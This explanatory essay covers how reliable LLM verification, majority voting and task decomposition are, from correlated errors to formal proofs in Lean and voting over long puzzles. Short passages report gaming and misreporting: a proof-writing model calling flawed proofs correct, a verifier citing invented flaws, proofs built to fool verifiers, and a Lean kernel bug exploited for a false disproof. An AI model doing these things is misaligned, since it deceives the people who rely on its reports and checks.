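An inconsistent verifier may be easier to improve than one that is consistently wrong, because repeating the check averages out random mistakes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four open models with two leading ones on proofs that people had graded. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but their repeated verdicts on the same proof disagreed up to 25% more often. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that many of its mistakes were not systematic.

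### Errors that models share

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of other model families. Stronger solvers were better at judging answers overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's errors.

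Reasoning training increased this contrast by making Qwen models better at verifying other families' answers but worse at verifying their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from another check because they have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The studies of reflection show that such phrases are weak evidence of real checking, but their explanation fits the table above, where a second check by the same model adds less than two points.

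Verification helped most with Sudoku, logical formulas and school mathematics, and less with factual questions, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

A different model can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different developers.

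People would show some of this agreement too, since a good multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figure. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error, and this affects accurate models most because they make fewer real mistakes. The comparison with random choice therefore probably overstates how similarly the models reason. A tempting wrong option is still a problem when one model is used to catch another's errors, whatever makes it tempting.

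Kim and colleagues also simulated that situation by marking each model's answers against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. It scored more accurate models too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges read free-text answers and gave a verdict. They measured the similarity of two models as

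(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. The measure is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was the more accurate by 10 points on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

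Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. This is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found similar mistakes across models, though in a single subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but using this would have required already knowing which model to believe.

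### Proofs written, checked and revised in a loop

Mathematical proofs are a good test of verifiers because there is often no final answer to compare. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, each of the six problems called for a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write proofs, check them and revise them, without web search or code:

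1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. With a different prompt, it checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
3. Optionally, it reviews the report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
4. It revises the solution using the report, and the new version goes back to step 2.
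5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist.

The system solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and picked its own best, Gemini scored 32%, Grok 21% and GPT-5 38%. MathArena, which grades models on new competitions, tested the Gemini version of the system on a contest for university students. It scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

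These are large gains for a model that checks itself, but not all of them come from error detection. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang report that it nearly always used them all on its first attempt. The second half of step 1 gave it the same number again, and solutions visibly improved before the verifier had seen them. Each round of revision gave it more tokens still. The comparison with 32 separate attempts doesn't show how much of the gain came from error detection, because none of those attempts could continue where another had stopped.

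Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but they write from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it did miss. Repeated checks catch errors that the verifier misses at random, but not errors that the model can't detect. If each check has an even chance of finding an error, only 3% of such errors survive five checks.

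In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Through reinforcement learning, the verifier learned to list a proof's problems and match the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

Under this reward, a verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with flaws that weren't there, and still receive the full reward. The researchers therefore used expert-graded examples to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. After they added its verdict to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. These quality figures may be inflated,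 because they come from the meta-verifier, whose verdicts the verifier was trained to improve.

The researchers then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. At first, this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its task so that it had to write a proof and then assess it, and gave it

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

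The model receives no reward for a worthless proof that it presents as perfect, up to 0.24 for the same proof with an honest account of its flaws, and 1 for a sound proof that it correctly recognises as sound. Its best strategy is therefore to fix the flaws it can find before it finishes, and its next best is to admit them.

This kind of reward also encourages the writer to find proofs that fool the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that a model is a trustworthy checker only if its chance of accepting a false claim is limited for every strategy the other side might use. An average acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes doesn't establish that limit. Shao and colleagues dealt with the problem by retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. In the last two rounds, they labelled these proofs automatically. The verifier wrote several reports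 on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws listed in them. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof was labelled correct.

They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Repeated checks can all miss the same flaw, however, and a flaw missing from every report enters the training data as sound reasoning.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports checking each one, then used the reports to revise the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to 16 times. Human experts judged that the model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from a Chinese olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually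 identified the real flaws in its proofs.

The DeepSeekMath-V2 result is the best evidence here that a model can learn to judge its own work, and it seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models gain little from checking themselves. The difference is probably due to training. The models in the earlier study were only prompted to check, while DeepSeekMath-V2 had learned from proofs and critiques that experts had marked, so its ability to check itself came from external feedback. The sample is small, at 24 problems, and can't show how often a wrong proof would pass 64 checks on an open question.

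Grading flawed proofs remains difficult for models without such training. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed versions, each worth between 0 and 7 points. Two human experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. On the paper's main measures of agreement, none of the 20 models matched the experts' marks as closely as the experts matched each other. Giving partial marks is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof, so some of these models could still be useful in a loop.

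### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives the Mathlib library as the main reason to use Lean, since many proofs can build on results already checked there. A small program called the kernel checks whether each proof follows the rules of logic. Mistakes elsewhere in the system cannot make a false theorem pass. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that users can export a proof and check it with separate software.

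In the odds formula, Lean's false acceptance rate is close to zero, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by a very large factor. A failed attempt to translate a proof into Lean is only weak evidence against it, because a correct proof also fails if one step is too brief or the library lacks a definition.

"Close to zero" is the right description because kernels have bugs too. Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July for a bug that let a specially constructed program get any statement accepted, including a false one. A published "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, had already relied on the bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof was produced with AI assistance, and they posted a fix an hour after receiving the report. A separately written checker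 did not have this bug, though it had recently had a different one. Using two checkers with different faults protects well against accidents, but less well against a program or model that searches for a proof exploiting both faults.

A much more common problem is that the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

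In this case nobody could be misled for long, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake is dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove than the intended one, for example by adding a condition that almost nothing satisfies. The kernel would then accept a valid proof of an uninteresting theorem. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it may misread the problem in the same way in both. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a related failure outside Lean. A verifier that was right on all 42 of its test cases failed in use because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems, and the verifier never received the final answer.

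### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

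Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only errors found within a day, so it is weak evidence about the error rate of the rest. Comparing manuscripts with and without a formal proof is more useful. Xena reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, since it rejects a proof with a wrong sign in an essential step. However, three related papers are too few to show that it does. If 45% of manuscripts have code, three unrelated ones would all lack it about 17% of the time by chance, and these three were not independent because they shared a single error.

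A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem, though a reader could easily assume it does. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main result. One manuscript offers a written argument for Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, and Xena supposes that some of the translations were unfinished when the company published.

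For the other theorems, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper and run the code. In November, Xena wrote that nobody had done this systematically for the whole release, but saw no reason to expect failures. Running the code can be a large job. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and an outside mathematician could compile it only after the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

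Comparing the statements can be harder still. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal version means, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in such a complicated statement would probably have made it false and therefore impossible to prove. This is a reasonable argument about accidental mistakes, but it does not cover those that make a theorem easier to prove.

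Even a correct formal statement may cover less than the paper. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to rely on the written proofs for that part.

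## A million moves without an error, and a puzzle where voting fails

Majority voting needs only several answers to the same question, whereas a verifier needs some way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Voting works well if the model's mistakes are occasional, and it fails if the model usually makes the same mistake on the same question. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting with a small model to complete a simple puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error. In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé reported that the same voting rule failed on a simple puzzle of fewer than 200 moves.

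### One call for each move

Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

Meyerson and colleagues cite 2025 results in which leading models, writing out the whole solution in one go, did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and failed completely with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same failure on long outputs even when the prompt contained an explicit rule for finding each move, so lack of a plan is not the only reason.

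Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a new call to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for every move. Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and software copies both into the next call. No call includes a long history, so past mistakes can't make new ones more likely the way they did in the running sums.

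The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. But it was around 1 in 1,000, which would mean about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle.

### Voting until one answer leads

To remove those errors, MAKER asks for each move several times and stops when one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. The wrong answer now wins. The original sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. The chance that it wins at all *s* steps is

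(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With *k* = 1, the first vote decides, and the expression reduces to *p*ˢ, the compounding formula. The table shows the expression's values for the 20-disk puzzle with *p* = 0.99.

| Lead required (*k*) | Odds of a right decision at each step | Expected wrong decisions | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically 0 |
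| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which is closer to gpt-4.1-mini's, the formula gives a 35% chance of finishing without an error for a lead of two votes and 99.9% for a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, which required more than three million calls. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell steeply with each further vote.

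Long tasks need few extra votes because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At *p* = 0.99, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of a flawless run. The next table gives the lead needed for a 90% chance of a flawless run.

| Number of steps | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 |
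|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| 1 million | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 11 | 57 |

The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1). For a million-step task, that is roughly 4 votes per step at 99% accuracy and 200 at 60%, so a better model still saves a lot of money, though it doesn't have to be an expensive one. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost projections, gpt-4.1-mini was far cheaper than the other proprietary models, including the reasoning model o3-mini, which made fewer errors per step.

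The same arithmetic explains why each call makes only one move. If a call made 100 moves, two replies would agree only if they matched on all 100. At 99% accuracy per move and with the same required lead, blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 about 23,000 times as much.

### Throwing away suspicious replies

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. A reply to one of these simple questions can take as few as 256 tokens. Once replies passed about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%.

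In one long reply, for example, gpt-4.1-mini treated disk 2 as free to move, although it lay under disk 1. The model therefore found three legal moves when, according to its instructions, there should have been exactly one, and wrote, "Is there a mistake in the analysis?" It listed the pegs again, made the same mistake, and kept repeating itself until it reached a 2,048-token limit. It had detected a contradiction but couldn't find the cause. MAKER doesn't try to correct such replies, because a fresh call is cheaper.

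Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in 1,000 votes, this would happen on about one step in the whole puzzle. The researchers found many more such steps when they accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting, and discarding those replies removed some of them.

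In an earlier check, two separate runs on the same 10,000 random steps had no step that went wrong in both. This shows that most errors don't repeat, but the sample covered only 1% of the puzzle and could easily have missed a handful of difficult steps.

The full run did contain one, step 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some replies read the list backwards. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Since an answer needed a lead of three votes to win, the right one can have had at most 10 of the 18.

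The wrong votes were also split, because some replies put disk 13 at the top of the peg and others at the bottom. MAKER counts two votes as equal only if both the move and the resulting position match. If all these replies had given the same position, the vote would have been even closer.

### What the experimenters supplied

The researchers gave the model the strategy in every call. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model moves disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. They also divided the task into a number of steps fixed in advance. Because each step has one right answer in a set format, a program could compare votes exactly. The program that read the replies also served as a small verifier, rejecting any position that didn't contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once.

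Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, meaning the ability to follow a plan, and left out the insight needed to find one. They also accept that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. The run is strong evidence that unreliable model calls can carry out a very long procedure once someone has reduced it to small steps whose results a program can compare, but it is not evidence that a model can divide up an unfamiliar task.

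In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, gpt-4.1-mini itself proposed how to split each problem in two, and other calls voted on the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a known method and a single right answer, so this is only a small step towards open-ended work.

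MAKER also can't recover from a wrong decision. If a wrong position had won the vote at any step, the next call would have taken it as correct and continued from it, just as the model in Serval's experiment kept counting from an altered number. The million-move run succeeded because voting stopped every error before it reached the next step.

### When the wrong answer is the favourite

The formula assumes that every step has the same *p*, and that *p* is above one half. Suppose instead that the model gets one step of the 20-disk puzzle right only 40% of the time, and that its wrong replies to that step all agree. Its average accuracy over the puzzle hardly changes, but with a required lead of four votes, the chance of a flawless run drops from 99% to 16%. Requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%, because a larger lead makes the more common answer more likely to win, and at this step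 that answer is wrong.

Voting therefore can't remove a systematic error. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) prove more generally that as the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs on which a single call is wrong more than half the time. (An input on which a call is wrong exactly half the time counts as half an input.) This resembles the limit on repeated checks by one verifier. The result slightly overstates the problem for questions with many possible wrong answers, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split.

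Correlation between votes slows the majority's convergence on the right answer but doesn't prevent it, as long as the shared causes behind the correlation never push accuracy below one half. Aksu calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, the vote share in a committee of a thousand varies about as much as it would among ten independent voters.

A single systematic error is enough to ruin the result of a chain where every step has to be right, whereas a few such errors lower the score only slightly on a test with separate questions.

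### Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The board is a single row of 2*n* + 1 cells, with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. Red moves only right and blue only left. A checker can slide into the empty cell next to it or jump over one checker of the other colour into the empty cell beyond. The aim is to swap the two colours, which takes *n*(*n* + 2) moves, or 195 with 13 checkers on each side.

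As in MAKER, each call made one move and wrote out the new board, and the prompt supplied a method for finding the move. The models were o4-mini and GPT-5.2, two OpenAI models capable of long reasoning. In the voting runs, an answer needed a lead of three votes to win. The last column shows the results of LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), Pushkin and Abbé's proposed remedy.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
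|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Length can't explain these results, because a constant error rate would make success less likely as the puzzle got longer. With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers a side and never solved it with 15, but it succeeded 96% of the time with 16.

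The o4-mini results support the same conclusion. A success rate of 14% over 143 moves implies an average accuracy of about 98.6% per move. If every move had that accuracy, voting would have raised the success rate to more than 99.9%, but it reached only 76%. The errors must therefore be concentrated on a few difficult steps. Where voting never led to success, this was probably because a wrong board was the most common answer on at least one of those steps.

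The models mostly chose the right move on these steps and then copied the board incorrectly. In 50 tries at each of two hard steps, o4-mini always picked the correct move but wrote one of only two boards. When it made an error, it typically left a checker out of a long unbroken row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé also tested the two halves of the task separately, with 32 votes per step, and o4-mini did about as badly at updating the board alone as at the whole task.

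Once a board with a missing checker wins the vote, it becomes the starting point for every later call. The next call could in principle count the checkers, but it has no earlier board for comparison and is asked only to find the next move. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

A simple program could have caught these errors. MAKER rejected any position with a missing disk, and a similar count of red and blue checkers would reject a board with one too few or one too many. The failure is therefore evidence about tasks where no program can recognise the error, but it doesn't show that MAKER's whole method would fail on this puzzle.

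### Looking several moves ahead

In LEAD, each call predicts the next eight moves and boards instead of one, so when the system reaches a given step, earlier calls have already predicted it. LEAD pools the predictions from a window of recent steps (three for o4-mini and four for GPT-5.2) and votes on them.

This helps because a step that is hard from one starting point may be easy from another. In the puzzle with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2's hardest step was number 63. The table shows how often the model got that step right, depending on where its prediction began.

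| Prediction began at | Step 63 correct |
|---|---|
| Step 63 | 50% |
| Step 62 | 74% |
| Step 61 | 100% |
| Step 60 | 100% |

Asking the model again at step 63 would only have produced more votes split evenly between right and wrong. The predictions from steps 60 and 61 added votes that did not share the error. With 50% accuracy, voting would still succeed about half the time, so this one step doesn't fully explain the 0% in the results above. Other hard steps, or a somewhat lower true accuracy, must have contributed.

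Looking ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy, since the model's predictions got worse the further they went, but it raised accuracy on the hardest steps. GPT-5.2's predictions stayed accurate for all eight moves if the first was correct. LEAD calls produce about eight times as much text as calls for a single move, so the comparison with ordinary voting doesn't give both methods the same amount of output. Using the extra output for more votes wouldn't have fixed the steps where a wrong board was the most common answer.

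LEAD makes a wrong board less likely to win, but like MAKER, it doesn't go back to correct a board it has already accepted.

### How much each call should see

Isolating each call keeps old errors out of its context, but it also removes information that could expose a new error. The best amount of context depends on which of these matters more. Anchan and Sen express a similar trade-off in a formula. Let *h* be the extra risk of failure each time one call hands its work to another, and let *g* be the amount by which the risk per step rises with each step kept in context. For a long task, the best number of steps per call is about

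√(2*h*/*g*).

If a handover adds 2% and each retained step adds 0.2 percentage points, the best length is four or five steps. These figures are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also tested their model on reconciling a ledger. They measured single calls and handovers, and predicted from these that a chain of calls handling five entries each would start to outperform one long call at about 10 entries. The chain did better with 20, 50 and 100 entries, but they didn't test shorter ledgers, so the crossing point is unconfirmed.

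In Towers of Hanoi, the position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs, so making one move per call is sensible. The same is nearly true of Checkers Jumping, but isolation still did harm there. The harm came from each call reaching its answer by only one route, rather than from lost information about the puzzle. When that route led to a consistent error, the calls produced no competing answer. The formula omits this harm because it assumes that steps fail independently.

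### Mixing models

Using a second model is another way to get a second route. Pushkin and Abbé compared where several models went wrong in the puzzle with 13 checkers a side, and found that error locations differed more between models than between repeated runs of the same model. For example, o4-mini's hardest steps included 150 and 168, while GPT-5.2's included 16 and 17. Pushkin and Abbé therefore suggest combining models.

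Combining votes from two models could help if they struggle on different steps. If one model is right 30% of the time on a step and the other 95%, an equal mixture of their votes is right 62.5% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes would then give the right answer more than 99% of the time, whereas the weaker model alone would almost always settle on the wrong one. If both models are right only 30% of the time, mixing their votes doesn't help.

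Results from question-answering tests are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. Under that statistical model, committees of any size still fail sometimes because their members share errors.

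*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model fails at once, which limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of their answers. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. That was more than twice the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so pairwise correlations can underestimate how often a whole panel fails together.

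These tests mostly measure knowledge and problem-solving, where models trained on similar texts can give the same plausible wrong answer. Losing count of a row of identical checkers is a different kind of mistake, and different models seem to make it at different steps. Mixing models is therefore more promising for carrying out a known procedure than for answering difficult questions. The models still need to be tested on the same steps first, because average accuracy doesn't show whether they fail in the same places.

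## Models that call copies of themselves

MAKER's designers divided the puzzle into single moves in advance, so the model never had to decide how to split the task. In a recursive scheme, a model splits a problem itself, gives the parts to copies of itself and builds an answer from their replies. The copies can split their parts further. This lets a system work on problems too large for one context window, but each extra call can introduce an error.

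### Training a model on combined answers

One early scheme used copies of a model to produce training data. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, looked for a way to train models on tasks that no person can demonstrate or grade, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Their method, iterated amplification, begins with a person and a weak model:

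1. The person takes a hard question and asks the model several easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions separately, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly.
4. The person starts again with the improved model, which can now handle harder subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer without help. Each round adds only one level of splitting, but after many rounds the model should approximate what a very large team of copies of the person could do.

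Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, with a program in place of the person. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 64 shuffles. A question about 64 shuffles can be split into two questions about 32. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of example splits, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues note that these results don't show whether people can usefully split realistic questions.

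A weakness of the method is that a copy's wrong answer to a subquestion can enter the combined answer, which then becomes training data for the next round. These tasks barely test this weakness.

### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano had described this problem in 2016. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of failure, and any failure ruins it, the answer fails about 10% of the time. Building a larger system from ten such answers raises the failure rate again, and after a few rounds failure is almost certain. Christiano proposed alternating rounds of splitting with a step called reliability amplification, which combines copies of an agent that usually works into a system that fails less often.

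In the proposed procedure, three copies discuss a question and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes. If each copy fails with probability ε, two or more fail with a probability of about 3ε², which is 0.03% when ε is 1%.

The difficult case is when one of the three copies fails, which happens with probability of about 3ε. A random choice among the three suggestions would then be bad one time in three, so the overall failure rate would still be about ε. The procedure therefore helps only if the two working copies can recognise a good suggestion more often than chance. If they always can, the failure rate falls to the order of ε². Christiano considered this the best case and thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely.

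Christiano also named several conditions. The working copies have to be able to agree. A calculation has one right answer, but an open question might have 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies that prefer different good answers can't settle on one, there may be no way to bring the failure rate below 1%. In a long task they also have to share a plan, because the next action may make sense only to a copy that knows the purpose of the previous action. The copies should be about equally capable, since a much more capable bad copy could make flawed suggestions that the others can't recognize as flawed. Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think about the question.

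Voting therefore costs some ability, while splitting adds ability and costs reliability. Suppose a round of splitting adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of voting takes away Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Repeating both can improve ability and reliability together if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, if each round of splitting multiplies the chance of failure by 10 and each round of voting divides it by 100, one round of voting makes up for two rounds of splitting. For a net gain in ability, each round of splitting must then add more than half the ability that a round of voting removes.

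A reader objected that the argument assumes a small chance of failure on every input. On questions where the agent usually fails, voting makes failure more likely. The reader suggested that Christiano had a different kind of failure in mind, in which an agent might occasionally stop acting in its user's interests, whatever the question. But the reader asked why that kind of failure wouldn't depend on the question too. The objection is clearly right for ordinary mistakes by language models, as the failure of voting on Checkers Jumping showed.

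### The arithmetic of a tree of calls

Suppose a call splits its problem into three parts, each part splits into three more, and so on for four levels. The model then makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls. If each call is right 99% of the time when its inputs are right, errors are independent, and one wrong call spoils the result, the final result is right with probability 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%.

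| Levels of splitting | Calls | Chance that all are right at 99% each | Error rate per call needed for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 1 in 400 |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 5 | 364 | 3% | 1 in 36,000 |

Aksu gives the general rule. If each call splits its problem into *b* parts and combines correct parts correctly with probability ρ, the reliability *r* of a tree with *d* levels is

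*r*(*d*) = ρ × *r*(*d* − 1)ᵇ,

where *r*(0) is the reliability of a call that answers directly. The decline is very fast for weak models. With three parts per call, direct answers that are right 55% of the time and combining that works 90% of the time, the tree is right 15% of the time after one level and 0.3% after two.

The result changes if the system checks each answer before passing it up. If checking reduces every call's error rate to η, the chance that a tree of *N* calls fails is at most *N*η. In Aksu's example, each call has a 55% chance of being right before checking, and each check multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. Seven checks per call are then enough to make the whole tree of 121 calls 99% reliable. Another level of splitting triples the number of calls, but keeping the same reliability takes less than one extra check per call.

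The computation these checks require is small only in comparison with the collapse they prevent. A check that multiplies the odds of an answer being right by four accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A right answer would pass seven such checks only 21% of the time, so each call would need about nine attempts on average to produce a passing answer.

Independence matters more for the checks than for the calls. The limit of *N*η holds even if errors in different calls are related, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. But seven checks multiply the odds by 4⁷ only if their errors are independent. In the earlier example of a verifier with a blind spot, repeated checks never raised reliability above 75%. If each call were 75% reliable, even a tree of four calls would be right only 32% of the time.

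Voting on every call has the same weakness. With three independent votes per call, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%, and the 121-call tree is right 96% of the time instead of 30%. But if half of those original errors are systematic, adding votes cannot raise the tree's accuracy above 55%.

These formulas describe tasks like a long proof, where every part has to be right. In some trees of calls, errors matter less. If a call counts a thousand labelled items, its total will still be nearly right when a few labels are wrong, and a call that searches for one passage can discard most of the replies it receives.

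### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

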